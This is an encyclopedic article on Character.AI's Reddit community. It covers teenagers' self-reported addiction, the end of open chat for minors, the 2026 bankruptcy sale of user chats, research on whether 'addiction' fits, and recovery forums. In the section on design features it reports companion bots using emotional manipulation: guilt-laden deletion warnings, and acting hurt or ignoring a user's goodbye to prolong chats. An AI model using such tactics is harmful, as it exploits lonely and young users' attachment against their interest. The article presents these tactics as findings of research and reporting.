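# Character.AI user forums: self-reported addiction, recovery groups and their use as evidence

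## Character.AI and its main Reddit community

Character.AI is an app and website where people hold written conversations, and act out stories, with characters that an AI model plays. Former Google researchers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. It is one of the best known companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for continuing social, emotional or role-play conversation and not for tasks. In October 2026 the company's court filings put its audience at roughly 12 million users a month, at least 2 million of them minors, and gave about two hours a day as the time they spend on the platform, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

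Users write the characters themselves, giving each one a name, a personality and an opening message. Once they publish a character, anyone else on the platform can chat with it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, reports more than 10 million characters. They include film heroes and celebrities, as well as invented boyfriends, fathers and therapists. The model answers each message in the character's voice. A user who dislikes an answer can edit it or have the model generate another, then continue from whichever version suits the story.

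Character.AI lets a user keep any number of chats going at once, whereas Replika, another companion app, gives each user a single companion. Character.AI has also emailed people in the name of new characters to draw them into more chats. A chat can run for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* explains. That archive became important in autumn 2026, when the company put itself up for sale.

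Until late 2025 the app was open to children. Its terms of service allowed users aged 13 and over, or 16 and over in the European Union, while Replika and a third app, Nomi, officially accepted only adults. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) chose to study Character.AI partly for that reason in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes enforcement of the app's age rules as weak, since anyone could sign up with a false age.

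### The forum and what people post there

Reddit is a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, written r/Name. Members post under pseudonyms, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. Moderators, usually volunteers, set the rules and remove content that breaks them. The main subreddit for Character.AI is r/CharacterAI. Namvarpour and colleagues give its size as over 2.5 million members, meaning accounts that have joined. Many of these members may never post, and some will have stopped using the app long ago.

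Unusually, company employees run r/CharacterAI together with other moderators and post official feedback threads there, so users who complain about the app on the forum are complaining partly to its makers. The app itself seems to offer little room for such discussion. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) collected over 3 million characters and found that some were actually notices, which creators had published as chatbots because they had no better way to reach their audience.

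*Me and My Bot* (2026) coded 5,504 posts from AI companion communities on Reddit and found that more than half were not about the poster's own relationship with a bot. Posts about bots in general tended to be about the platform. The proportions on r/CharacterAI may differ, but press accounts of the forum similarly describe long runs of posts about updates, limits and bugs.

Members regularly post about quitting. Namvarpour and colleagues searched the forum from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", and found 6,133 posts. They narrowed these to 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 36 of these, the writer asked other members how to stop. Some wanted tips for staying off the site for more than an hour, and others had quit, come back, and were afraid that they would quit and return again.

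How moderators handle such posts is harder to establish. Of the 6,133 search results, 170 (under 3 per cent) were marked "removed" or "deleted". The marks do not distinguish posts removed by moderators from those deleted by their authors, and an archive can keep a copy of a post that Reddit no longer shows. Still, the figure gives no sign of mass removal. Members have also voted posts about quitting to the top of the forum. When 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* listed recent top posts, one asked who else was leaving and another casually announced that an addiction seemed to be over. However, both appeared during a revolt against the company's changes to the app, when "quitting" often meant leaving a product that had got worse. People who want to stop and cannot are in a different position, and some of them move to separate recovery forums, where members help each other quit or cut down.

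### Filters and vanished characters

The forum and the company have long disagreed about the content filter, which blocks a character's reply when it breaks the rules on sexual or violent material. Among the 318 teenagers' posts, 17 gave excessive censorship as a reason for using the app less or not at all. One writer gave up when the filter started blocking hugs. Another complained that even a greeting could break the rules.

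Adults make similar complaints. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that dissatisfaction often followed what users believed were tighter limits on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play, especially on Character.AI and Replika. Many of these users did not understand the moderation rules or the model updates, and inferred that the policy had changed when a character behaved differently from one month to the next.

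The company has also deleted characters, including personas based on copyrighted works. For users with a long story under way, this was a different kind of loss from a blocked reply. One teenager in the sample grieved the loss of several favourites despite calling the dependence on them very unhealthy. Namvarpour and colleagues code such distress over updates as a form of withdrawal, and irritation with the filter as a route out of heavy use. The company's restrictions therefore drove some users away and hurt others who stayed, and complaint counts alone can't distinguish the two groups.

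### The end of open-ended chat for minors

The largest restriction came in November 2025. The company had already given teenagers a version of the app with limits on romantic and mature content. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with characters. It first capped them at two hours a day, then ended their access on 25 November. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers.

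The company made the decision under legal pressure. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued it, and other families later sued as well. The company settled several of these cases in January 2026.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a second study from the same research group, covers teenagers' reactions. The researchers drew 17,053 short quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts come from many subreddits and concern several apps, with Character.AI prominent among them. To protect the writers, the researchers do not say which forum each quotation came from. The findings therefore describe teenage users of companion apps across Reddit, and only partly those on r/CharacterAI.

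One writer had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. In their view, the safety measure took away a support and put nothing in its place. Others mainly argued with the policy. One wrote that many teenagers came for comfort, creativity and help through bad moments, and that sexual content was not the main attraction. Another proposed that platforms block sexual material and set sensible limits for younger users, which rejects a total ban but concedes a good deal to the company. Other posts in the collection show why a company might not trust a narrower rule. In one, a character continued making unwanted advances after the writer had said they were under age.

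Platforms that bar minors have to check users' ages, and these checks caused problems too. One user stopped using a platform when it switched them to a restricted mode and asked to verify their face, because they worried about hacking and being identified. A face scan is a lot to ask of people who chose a chatbot because nobody would know what they told it.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the distress such changes cause in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions on which a platform altered or ended people's access to an AI companion, including several at Character.AI, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of them. For each one, they collected every post and comment in the platform's subreddits from 90 days before the change to 14 days after, about 7.1 million in all. They used text classifiers to estimate the share of each day's posts that expressed anxiety,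 stress, loneliness and similar states. They then used a statistical model to test for a jump on the day of the change, with r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa as controls for other events at the time.

On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately, and grief language became more intense. On several measures, the increases were larger when the change removed a way of relating to the companion, as a ban on chat does, than when it only made the companion worse.

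The estimate is an average over many platforms, so it does not give the size of the reaction on r/CharacterAI in November 2025. The list of changes behind it also leans towards finding distress, because Do and colleagues included a change that did not cut off access completely only if there was a documented negative reaction to it. The estimate can still show that the complaints came with a measurable shift in the writing across whole forums, but it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary update.

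### Advertising, a new model and the splinter forums

Adults kept their chats, but many also became hostile to the company in the year before the bankruptcy. The company put many advertisements in the app, tightened usage limits for people who did not pay, added content restrictions and age verification, and promoted a feature that animates characters in video. It also replaced several AI models that users liked with PipSqueak 2. Users told each other that characters had become repetitive, no longer matched their old personalities, and narrated action without joining in the dialogue.

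404 Media found hundreds of posts on r/CharacterAI complaining that the app had become useless. A feedback thread that employees had opened about the PipSqueak 2 update drew about 1,000 comments, almost all hostile. The reporter had never seen a user base so uniformly upset. Do and colleagues score the update low on relational discontinuity, one of their four risk factors, which asks whether a change removes or severely limits a way of relating to the companion. The characters remained available and only their quality suffered. The anger on the forum does not contradict that score, since anger at a product and grief for a companion are different reactions, but it shows that users can protest loudly even when a change leaves the characters available.

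Some unhappy users set up their own forums. 404 Media names r/CharacterAIRevolution, r/CAIRevolution, r/Characterai_rebellion, r/characteraiventing and r/CharacteraiResistance, whose members look for alternative apps or organise against the changes. Their members typically want the old Character.AI back, or something as good, and may not want to chat less, which distinguishes these forums from the recovery forums.

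### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which in the US lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' fear of litigation. The company also conceded in its filings that the business could not have sustained itself even without the lawsuits, according to Koebler's (2026) *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. Koebler interprets the changes that had enraged the forum as a failed attempt to cut the app's running costs.

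The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the app was still running and that paid subscriptions continued. It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or perhaps early December, and would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Users could export their data or delete their accounts in the meantime. Exported text may not preserve what users valued in it. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study of teenagers thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the companion they had known.

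In mid-November a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million for the app and its user data. The contract depended on transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that nothing obliged a buyer to protect the conversations, as Duncan (2026) describes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. By their count, the records covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The judge let the bid go forward on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking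 to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction, which the court had scheduled for 1 December. The company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and valued the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's technology. Its deal excludes users' chats.

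As of 5 December 2026, neither sale was final. The court had first planned its hearing for 3 and 4 December, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but the hearing is now set for 7 and 8 December. If the judge approves, the company expects to close both deals on or about 31 December. Adult users would then keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner, and the app would stay open. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is the backup if the first bidder's deal fails.

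The company has promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data tied to them, to Smirks and Pangs. It did not explain in its announcement what will happen to those records. The promise also depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If a teenager signed up with a false age and no later check caught it, the company would treat them as an adult and transfer their chats to the new owner.

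## What users describe as addiction, and whether the word fits

Teenagers on r/CharacterAI often call themselves addicted, so Namvarpour and colleagues searched for that word. In their own analysis, though, they prefer "overreliance", meaning use that a person finds excessive, harmful or hard to stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of British Columbia, drew on a wider set of Reddit posts. They argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that chatbot addiction is real and takes three forms. Both teams compared what users wrote with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's checklist for behavioural addictions, meaning compulsive behaviour that involves no drug.

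### The components model

Griffiths's checklist, known as the components model, has six parts. *Salience* means that an activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour. One teenager had regarded a character as a girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. *Mood modification* means using the activity to change how one feels, as another teenager did by having bots offer comfort and encouragement. *Tolerance* means needing more of the activity to get the same effect. The closest examples in the posts describe increasing use. One writer opened the app only occasionally until depression set in, then used it every day.

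*Withdrawal* means feeling bad after stopping or when unable to continue. One teenager had deleted the app but still thought about the characters daily and felt guilty for abandoning them. *Conflict* means the activity interferes with the rest of the person's life, or the person feels torn about it. A pupil who spent every break and lunch hour on the app, and had skipped classes for it, asked the forum how to stop. *Relapse* is going back after trying to quit or cut down. Another teenager had deleted the app many times and always reinstalled it when feeling low.

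Some accounts include nearly everything on the list. One user in the UBC collection said they went back to the chats whenever they tried to take up an old hobby, and reinstalled the app every time they deleted it. They said that doing anything else made their chest hurt, and that only chatting relieved the stress.

Of the six parts, conflict and relapse are stronger evidence of addiction than preoccupation or improved mood, because they involve harm or a failed attempt to stop. Someone who has just fallen in love or taken up running may also think of little else and feel better for it.

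### Teenagers on r/CharacterAI

Namvarpour and colleagues narrowed 6,133 search results to the 318 posts they analysed. Removing 428 duplicates and 170 deleted posts left 5,535, though the paper gives the number removed as 746, which does not fit its own totals. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to estimate from the text whether each writer was aged 13 to 17. On 100 test posts, the model's agreement with the first author had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This step left 497 posts, which the researchers cut to 318 by hand. The posts came from 291 accounts, 268 of which contributed only one, so a few prolific writers can't explain the results.

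The team used thematic analysis, in which researchers label recurring ideas in a text with codes and group the codes into themes. The team derived the codes for teenagers' stated reasons for starting from the posts themselves. For addiction, the coder began with Griffiths's six components and looked for passages that matched them.

Most posts gave no reason for starting, but those that did usually described distress. Teenagers used the app to cope with stress or escape problems in 39 posts, to ease loneliness in 24, and as mental health support in 13. One had built a bot to act as a kind father. Only 10 posts mentioned a creative outlet and 8 mentioned entertainment. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that teenagers who came to overrely on the app were more likely to have started for emotional reasons than for fun. That fits their sample, but they had no comparison group of untroubled users,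 so the posts can't show that lonely teenagers are more likely than bored ones to become overreliant.

Conflict was the most common component of addiction. In 60 posts, users were frustrated with use they saw as excessive and could not stop. In 40, they put the app ahead of everything else, and in 16 they had given up hobbies. Under salience, 43 posts described attachment to bots and 30 described obsessive use. Only 15 posts described relapse, and 5 described increased use.

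Some of the smaller counts need careful interpretation. Withdrawal covers three codes: users upset by updates to the app (22 posts), trying similar sites (6), and characters that stayed on the writer's mind after quitting (only 5). The count for mood modification, 13 posts, is probably too low, since the 39 posts about coping describe much the same thing but are counted under a different heading.

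### The wider Reddit sample

Shen and colleagues collected posts from 14 subreddits about AI, addiction or general advice. They ranked the posts by how closely their meaning matched the search phrases, checked the top 100 from each forum by hand, and included up to three popular comments per post. This gave 794 entries from between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and April 2025. Three coders kept the 334 in which people reported addiction in themselves. Many of the accounts quoted in the paper concern Character.AI, but the sample also covers ChatGPT and other chatbots.

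The coders found symptoms in 197 of the 334 entries. The other 137 writers said they were addicted, or feared they might be, but described nothing the coders could class as a symptom. The table sets the UBC counts beside the most common code for each component in the teenagers' posts. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the UBC counts cover a whole component and the teenagers' figures cover only one code within it.

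| Component | Most common code in the teenagers' posts (of 318) | UBC entries (of 197 with symptoms) |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Attached to bots: 43 | 109 |
| Conflict | Frustrated with own use: 60 | 63 |
| Relapse | Went back after quitting: 15 | 45 |
| Withdrawal | Upset by updates: 22 | 38 |
| Mood modification | Use improves mood: 13 | 28 |
| Tolerance | Began innocently and grew: 13 | Not listed |

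Shen and colleagues also recorded symptoms not on Griffiths's list. In 47 entries people had trouble managing their emotions, and in 24 they noticed changes in their thinking, such as brain fog or worse writing. Two people who were trying to stay away from chatbots had dreams about using them.

Of the signs of addiction, tolerance fits worst. Tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, but most of the teenagers' accounts describe only growing use. The UBC team did not observe tolerance in the usual sense. They suggest that it may take another form in chatbot users, who open more chats and turn to the bot for more kinds of help. Similarly, in gaming research, players rarely spoke of needing more time and talked more about new rewards. But people who simply find an app useful also find more uses for it, so a looser definition of tolerance would include many contented users.

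Shen and colleagues propose that chatbots draw people in by giving them exactly what they want for very little effort, an idea they call the "AI Genie". Topics, characters and chats are practically unlimited, and users can adjust any of them by typing a request. One user constantly thought about how to continue the countless stories they had begun. The AI Genie idea explains the app's appeal well, but it is less useful for explaining why some people can't stop, since the app offers every user the same things.

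The team describes three types of addiction, which help answer whether the word fits. In Escapist Roleplay, the largest with 125 entries, people become absorbed in fictional worlds and often prefer them to their own lives. Pseudosocial Companion, with 86, covers people attached to a chatbot as if it were a real friend or partner. Epistemic Rabbit Hole, with 13, covers compulsive question-asking. One user in this group found going back to Google unsettling because blog posts took so long to get to the point. The remaining 110 entries have no type.

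The two large types come with different problems. In 22 of the roleplay entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One person had daydreamed this way for years and found that Character.AI made it far more intense. Loneliness came up in 23 companion entries and only 8 roleplay entries. The types can overlap, since someone who writes endless stories about one beloved character could belong to either, and the coders settled such cases by discussion. Still, the size of the roleplay group is a useful correction to earlier research, which concentrated on companionship.

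### Design features that users blame

Users linked their habit most often to customisation, which appears in 32 entries across the three types, followed by the limitless supply of content in 27, the bots' agreeableness in 18 and their constant availability in 12. One user with low self-esteem got hooked on having someone there at any hour to compliment them. Shen also points to the speed of the replies. She told a reporter in CP24's *‘It’s just been my best friend’* (2026) that a chatbot always responds at once, whereas nobody is guaranteed an answer on social media.

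Another 15 entries concern what the UBC team calls emotional manipulation. In the clearest example, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts in 2025 that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". One user found the "we" manipulative and thought the company was counting on young users to change their minds at the last moment. Designers call this confirmshaming, which Hiniker, Chen and colleagues define in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026) as emotional language in a dialog box implying that the user's choice is a disappointment. The warning appears only to people who have already decided to leave, so it can't have created the habit, though it may weaken their resolve.

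Experiments suggest that emotional appeals keep people chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the messages that companion apps send when a user says goodbye. It identified six tactics, including acting hurt and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye. All six made people stay longer and exchange more messages than in a control condition without them, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Five of the six companies in the study used such tactics. Staying longer after saying goodbye is far from addiction, but these results are evidence about the apps' design that does not depend on users' own explanations.

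In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a UBC press release from April 2026, Dongwook Yoon, the UBC study's senior author, blames deliberate design decisions by some companies for keeping users online regardless of their health. Although Reddit posts are good evidence that a feature troubled the people who wrote them, they reveal little about what its designers intended.

### The case against the label

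Yoon also complains in the release that some researchers deny AI addiction is a real issue. His team's paper cites one such critique, *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025), which came out before either Reddit study and deals mainly with surveys of ChatGPT users. The three researchers want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which means real difficulty in managing school, work or relationships, before they call a behaviour addictive. They found no robust evidence of this kind for chatbots.

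They also object to the way researchers measure the problem. At least four questionnaires on ChatGPT addiction existed by then, all modelled on the criteria for drug use. In a psychiatric review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) counts at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use and warns of circular reasoning, in which researchers take the signs of an older addiction, ask chatbot users whether they have them, and treat a high score as proof of a new one. Questionnaires about social media have drawn the same objection, for instance in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026).

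Sorting posts under six ready-made headings can make them look more like addiction than they are. Namvarpour and colleagues accept that the model may have oversimplified the teenagers' emotions, and anger at an update is an odd fit for withdrawal. It is somewhat reassuring that the UBC study did not find tolerance, since a method biased towards finding addiction would presumably have produced evidence of all six parts.

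The remaining objection is that the word itself can do harm. New technologies have often caused moral panics, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues fear that calling ordinary habits an illness will lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. Some of the teenagers already hid their use because they expected to be judged. A medical label might bring them relief or more shame, and neither study shows which.

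Shen and colleagues reply that their users' accounts supply the concrete examples of harm that the critics found missing. They agree that over-diagnosis is a danger, but think that missing real problems is one too. They also point to gaming, where researchers still dispute the formal diagnosis but agree that some players are seriously harmed. This partly answers the critics. Skipped classes, lost sleep and abandoned friendships are impairments if the accounts are accurate, and there are now too many such accounts to dismiss the subject. But the critics asked for robust evidence, and these are unchecked accounts from people selected for describing themselves as addicted.

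It is also unclear whether distress or dependence comes first. Vasiliu cites a study that followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The link was explained by using AI to escape bad feelings or make up for missing company, not by using it for entertainment. The Character.AI posts about coping and loneliness fit that pattern, as do the 18 in which use fell once the writer had new friends, a partner or other priorities. For some of these teenagers, heavy use may therefore be a sign of another problem, though the app could still harm them, for example by keeping them from sleeping.

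No diagnostic manual recognises chatbot addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Researchers have not agreed on terms either. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review of 37 studies of problematic AI use, found that some use "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others reserve "addiction" for something much more severe.

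### Heavy use without reported harm

A teenager who spends hours a day on Character.AI, enjoys it and reports no harm is a hard case for any definition of addiction. One post in the Drexel University sample collected by Namvarpour and colleagues comes close to this case. Its writer admitted to spending a lot of time on the app and asked whether that was really bad if it brought them joy. The researchers classified the post under "conflict" because the writer was questioning whether to feel guilty.

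The nearest official test is the ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder, which has three core features that typically persist over 12 months: impaired control, growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. The teenager in the hard case doesn't clearly meet any of them, so "addiction" is the wrong word for what this teenager reports. Long hours suggest that the app is a high priority, but not that it has displaced anything else.

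Hours of use are a poor guide in any case. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who spent about two hours a day role-playing with five virtual lovers on ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. His sleep and work suffered, even though he spent far less time than some of the teenagers reported. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ended the romantic role-play, and he improved over the next ten days.

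Attachment to a bot does not show whether a user is addicted either. A teenager who cries because a favourite bot is down may still have no trouble getting to school. Absorption in a story can even lead to creative work outside the app. One teenager was drawing a fan manga based on a plot developed with a bot, while another, equally absorbed, had stopped drawing and writing because all their ideas went to the bot.

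People also use the word "addicted" more loosely than clinicians do. A Character.AI user quoted in *Technically Love* asked whether using the app to feel like a good person counted as addiction, and said they did not regard the bot as real. That is mood modification, which on its own also describes many hobbies. A 65-year-old man in Alberta said in the CP24 article that he was probably addicted to his chatbot but saw nothing bad in it. He had turned to it after his marriage ended, while living in a small town where he knew nobody.

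The assessment of the teenager would change if they tried to cut down and failed, or if their schoolwork or friendships began to suffer. Family or friends might notice first. In 10 of the 318 posts, they were already worried about the writer.

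## How users try to quit, and the forums that help them

Deleting the app is one of the most common ways users try to quit a chatbot, and it often fails. *Inside 'AI Addiction' Support Groups*, a mid-2025 article in 404 Media, describes Nathan, a high-school student who had been staying up at night to talk to characters on Character.AI. He deleted the app in November 2023, the day after a sleepover where he had caught himself wanting to leave his friends to chat with the bots. He reinstalled it the following autumn and deleted it again a few months later.

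When Nathan first tried to quit, he looked on Reddit for people in the same position. Other users criticised people who posted that they had deleted their accounts, he said, and he began to wonder whether he had misunderstood his own behaviour. He had no group to turn to, so he blocked the website and tried to spend more time in the real world.

### The recovery forums

Aspen Deguzman, a teenager from Southern California, started r/Character_AI_Recovery in 2023. Deguzman had first used Character.AI to write stories and role-play, then began telling the bots about arguments at home, and they replied instantly and without judgement. Soon Deguzman was lying awake talking to bots and forgetting schoolwork. Deguzman thinks an anonymous forum lets people admit to this without feeling ashamed.

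WORLD's *My chatbot companion*, from about January 2025, describes a Reddit recovery group with more than 300 members. The article does not name the group, but the description fits r/Character_AI_Recovery, which had more than 800 members when 404 Media reported on it about six months later. If both figures are for the same forum, its membership more than doubled in half a year, and Deguzman did take on a second moderator around the start of that period because hundreds of people had joined. The main forum, r/CharacterAI, was still roughly 3,000 times as large. Both counts predate the ban on open-ended chat for minors, which could have changed membership a good deal since.

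Members post how many days they have gone without the app, confess relapses and announce recoveries. Some write within hours of quitting. They call themselves "clean", and WORLD compares their messages to meetings of Alcoholics Anonymous. One member was grieving as if for a loved one, but knew the characters were not real people.

Users who relapse restart their day count. A middle-school pupil whom WORLD calls Ava had relapsed more than 20 times before she joined the group. On 1 December she posted a new Day 1, and she was focusing on writing fan fiction instead. A day count is more useful to someone who wants to stop completely than to someone cutting down gradually, as Deguzman was in mid-2025, playing Roblox and other games when the urge to chat came.

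The company's marketing emails made quitting harder for some users. One member of r/Character_AI_Recovery complained of constant messages from characters, as though the app knew about the addiction. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and dozens of digital rights groups complained about such emails to the US Federal Trade Commission, calling them an addictive design tactic.

A second forum, r/ChatbotAddiction, is open to users of any chatbot, and many of its members want to stop using ChatGPT. It has a weekly "check-up" thread where people report how they are doing. One of its early members is David, a 40-year-old web developer from Michigan, who also created the smaller r/AI_Addiction. He had trouble with the general assistants Claude and ChatGPT, not Character.AI, after he started using them for coding, story writing and a kind of therapy. Eventually he was spending entire eight-hour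 working days on them, and he once went to a client meeting with the project unfinished. He also cancelled plans with his wife to stay in his office typing.

David compares the chats to a slot machine. If he dislikes a reply, he regenerates it until he gets one he really likes. Character.AI also lets users regenerate replies. The comparison helps explain why a disappointing reply may keep someone in the chat, since the next one might be good. It applies less well to users who are attached to one character and want it to stay the same.

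He said he can stay away for a week or two, and then it is as if someone had flipped a light switch. When he raised the problem with his therapist a few years earlier, he felt brushed off. Several others told 404 Media that they had gone to online groups because therapists had not taken them seriously or they did not know where else to go. These accounts explain why a teenager and a web developer ended up running support groups, but they are a few people's memories of their own treatment and can't show how therapists in general respond.

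### Twelve-step groups

Some people want more structure than a subreddit offers. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous is a volunteer fellowship that applies the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous to compulsive technology use. It holds free daily online meetings in English, and other meetings in ten more languages. According to Knopf (2023), in *Technology addiction*, it launched in 2017 and had thousands of members. By July 2026 its home page listed AI addiction alongside gaming, pornography and online shopping. Coleman (2026), in *Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction*, describes a wave of people seeking this kind of group support.

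Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous offers AI users its standard programme. Its *Recovering from AI Addiction* advises newcomers to try six meetings within a short time before deciding whether the group can help. Members phone one another daily between meetings, and each finds a sponsor, an experienced member who serves as an informal mentor and helps them work through the steps. The fellowship also encourages therapy and other outside help. The text appears to have been adapted from material on another addiction, since one sentence gives "impulsive buying dependence" as the cause of members' isolation.

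Members decide for themselves what sobriety means. Some give up AI tools altogether, while others allow an exception for required work, which would matter to a programmer like David. Character.AI users rarely need that exception, because few people need a role-play app for their job.

The fellowship offers a ten-question checklist and suggests that anyone who answers yes to "several" consider getting support. Some questions cover real problems, such as setting limits and breaking them, or putting studies or a career at risk. But many contented users would also answer yes to others, such as whether they turn to AI in every free moment. The checklist may help someone decide whether to attend a meeting, but a high score is not a diagnosis.

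Another peer group, the Human Line, serves people harmed by long conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming what they said. It began as a Reddit chat and moved to Discord when the chat became unwieldy. Its moderators tell members that the group does not replace professional therapy (Michigan Public, 2026).

### Why teenagers stop or cut down

Many people reduce their use without joining any group. Namvarpour and colleagues studied 318 posts by teenagers on r/CharacterAI and found that the most common reason for cutting back was realising that the app was doing harm, which appeared in 40 posts. One writer had quit a week earlier, after seeing that they had spent a whole summer talking to AI and were no closer to a real romance. Others imagined looking back, including one who did not want to remember being 17 as a time of obsessing over AI chats and scrolling Reddit.

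The researchers coded teenagers as realising the harm if they recognised that their use was unhealthy, whether or not they had managed to change it. Most of the users who wrote the 36 posts asking how to quit had not yet succeeded.

For the remaining two reasons, people did use the app less. In 18 posts, they had found new company or other priorities. One writer lost the urge after spending more time with friends, and another saw no point in role-playing romance after finding a boyfriend. Often these users had not decided to quit. In 17 posts, people used the app less because the filters irritated them. One had spent more than ten hours a day on it but lost interest after the company restricted violent content. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that the filters pushed such users away without meeting the needs that had brought them to the app.

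Attachment can make leaving feel like a betrayal. In their later study of teenagers on Reddit, Namvarpour and colleagues describe a character that acted upset whenever its user mentioned going away for a while. Another teenager knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. One of the researchers says in Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* that stepping away can feel like distancing oneself from something meaningful. Advice for breaking a habit, such as deleting the app or blocking the site, doesn't address that guilt.

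### Which methods users say helped

In 79 of the 334 entries in Shen and colleagues' wider Reddit sample, the writer had tried a method of quitting and said whether it helped. The most common method, which the team calls "breaking the habit", was to stop or cut down directly, often by deleting the app or the account. It helped in 13 entries and failed in 15. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still could not stop.

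Replacing the chatbot seemed to work much better. Twelve entries concerned alternative outlets, meaning activities similar to the chats, such as writing the stories down, drawing, gaming, or role-playing with other people online, and eight more concerned hobbies. In 18 of 19 entries from users of the Escapist Roleplay type, the user said these substitutes helped. One user recommended matching the hobby to the characters, so that someone who role-played with chefs would try new recipes and someone who role-played with athletes would take up a sport.

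The coding may have widened the striking gap between 13 of 28 and 18 of 19, because the coders assigned only one strategy to each entry. One user permanently deleted the app and replaced it with old and new friends, and the paper presents this as a success for making real connections, although deletion was part of it. If the coders treated other mixed cases the same way, "breaking the habit" would mainly include people who deleted the app and put nothing in its place. Those people may well be the most likely to fail, but in that case the lesson is to combine the two methods, and the figures make deletion by itself look less effective than it is.

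The figures also cannot show that substitutes suit role-players better than companion users, because only 20 entries rated these two strategies and 19 of them came from role-players.

Seven entries allow a very small comparison between user types on whether making real connections helped. Users of the Pseudosocial Companion type reported that it did in all four of their entries, while role-players reported that it did not in all three of theirs. If type made no difference, the four successes could be distributed among the seven entries in 35 equally likely ways, only one of which gives all four to the companion users. The probability of this split arising by chance would therefore be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

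That would pass the usual 5 per cent test if the team had set out to check only this result. But they compared the types on many symptoms, design features, circumstances and strategies, and this result stood out. If type made no difference, a one-in-35 result would still appear at least once in 20 independent comparisons about 44 per cent of the time. The finding is also fragile because the coders had to choose one type for users who fit both. If they had classified just one of the four successful companion users as a role-player, the probability would have risen from 1 in 35 to 4 in 35, or about 11 per cent.

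Shen and colleagues rightly call the result exploratory, but it is plausible, since loneliness came up far more often among companion users and friends are an obvious remedy for it. The 18 teenagers whose use fell after their social lives improved also support it. In several of those cases, though, the friends came first and the urge faded afterwards. Making friends in order to quit is harder, particularly for someone who turned to bots because talking to people was difficult.

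### What other users reply

Teenagers also ask for help on r/CharacterAI itself, among people who still use and enjoy the app. In *You Need to Drop the App*, Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues (2026) studied the replies to 144 Reddit posts by teenagers about their overreliance on Character.AI. They examined 973 comment trees, about seven per post, each made up of a direct reply to the post and everything beneath it.

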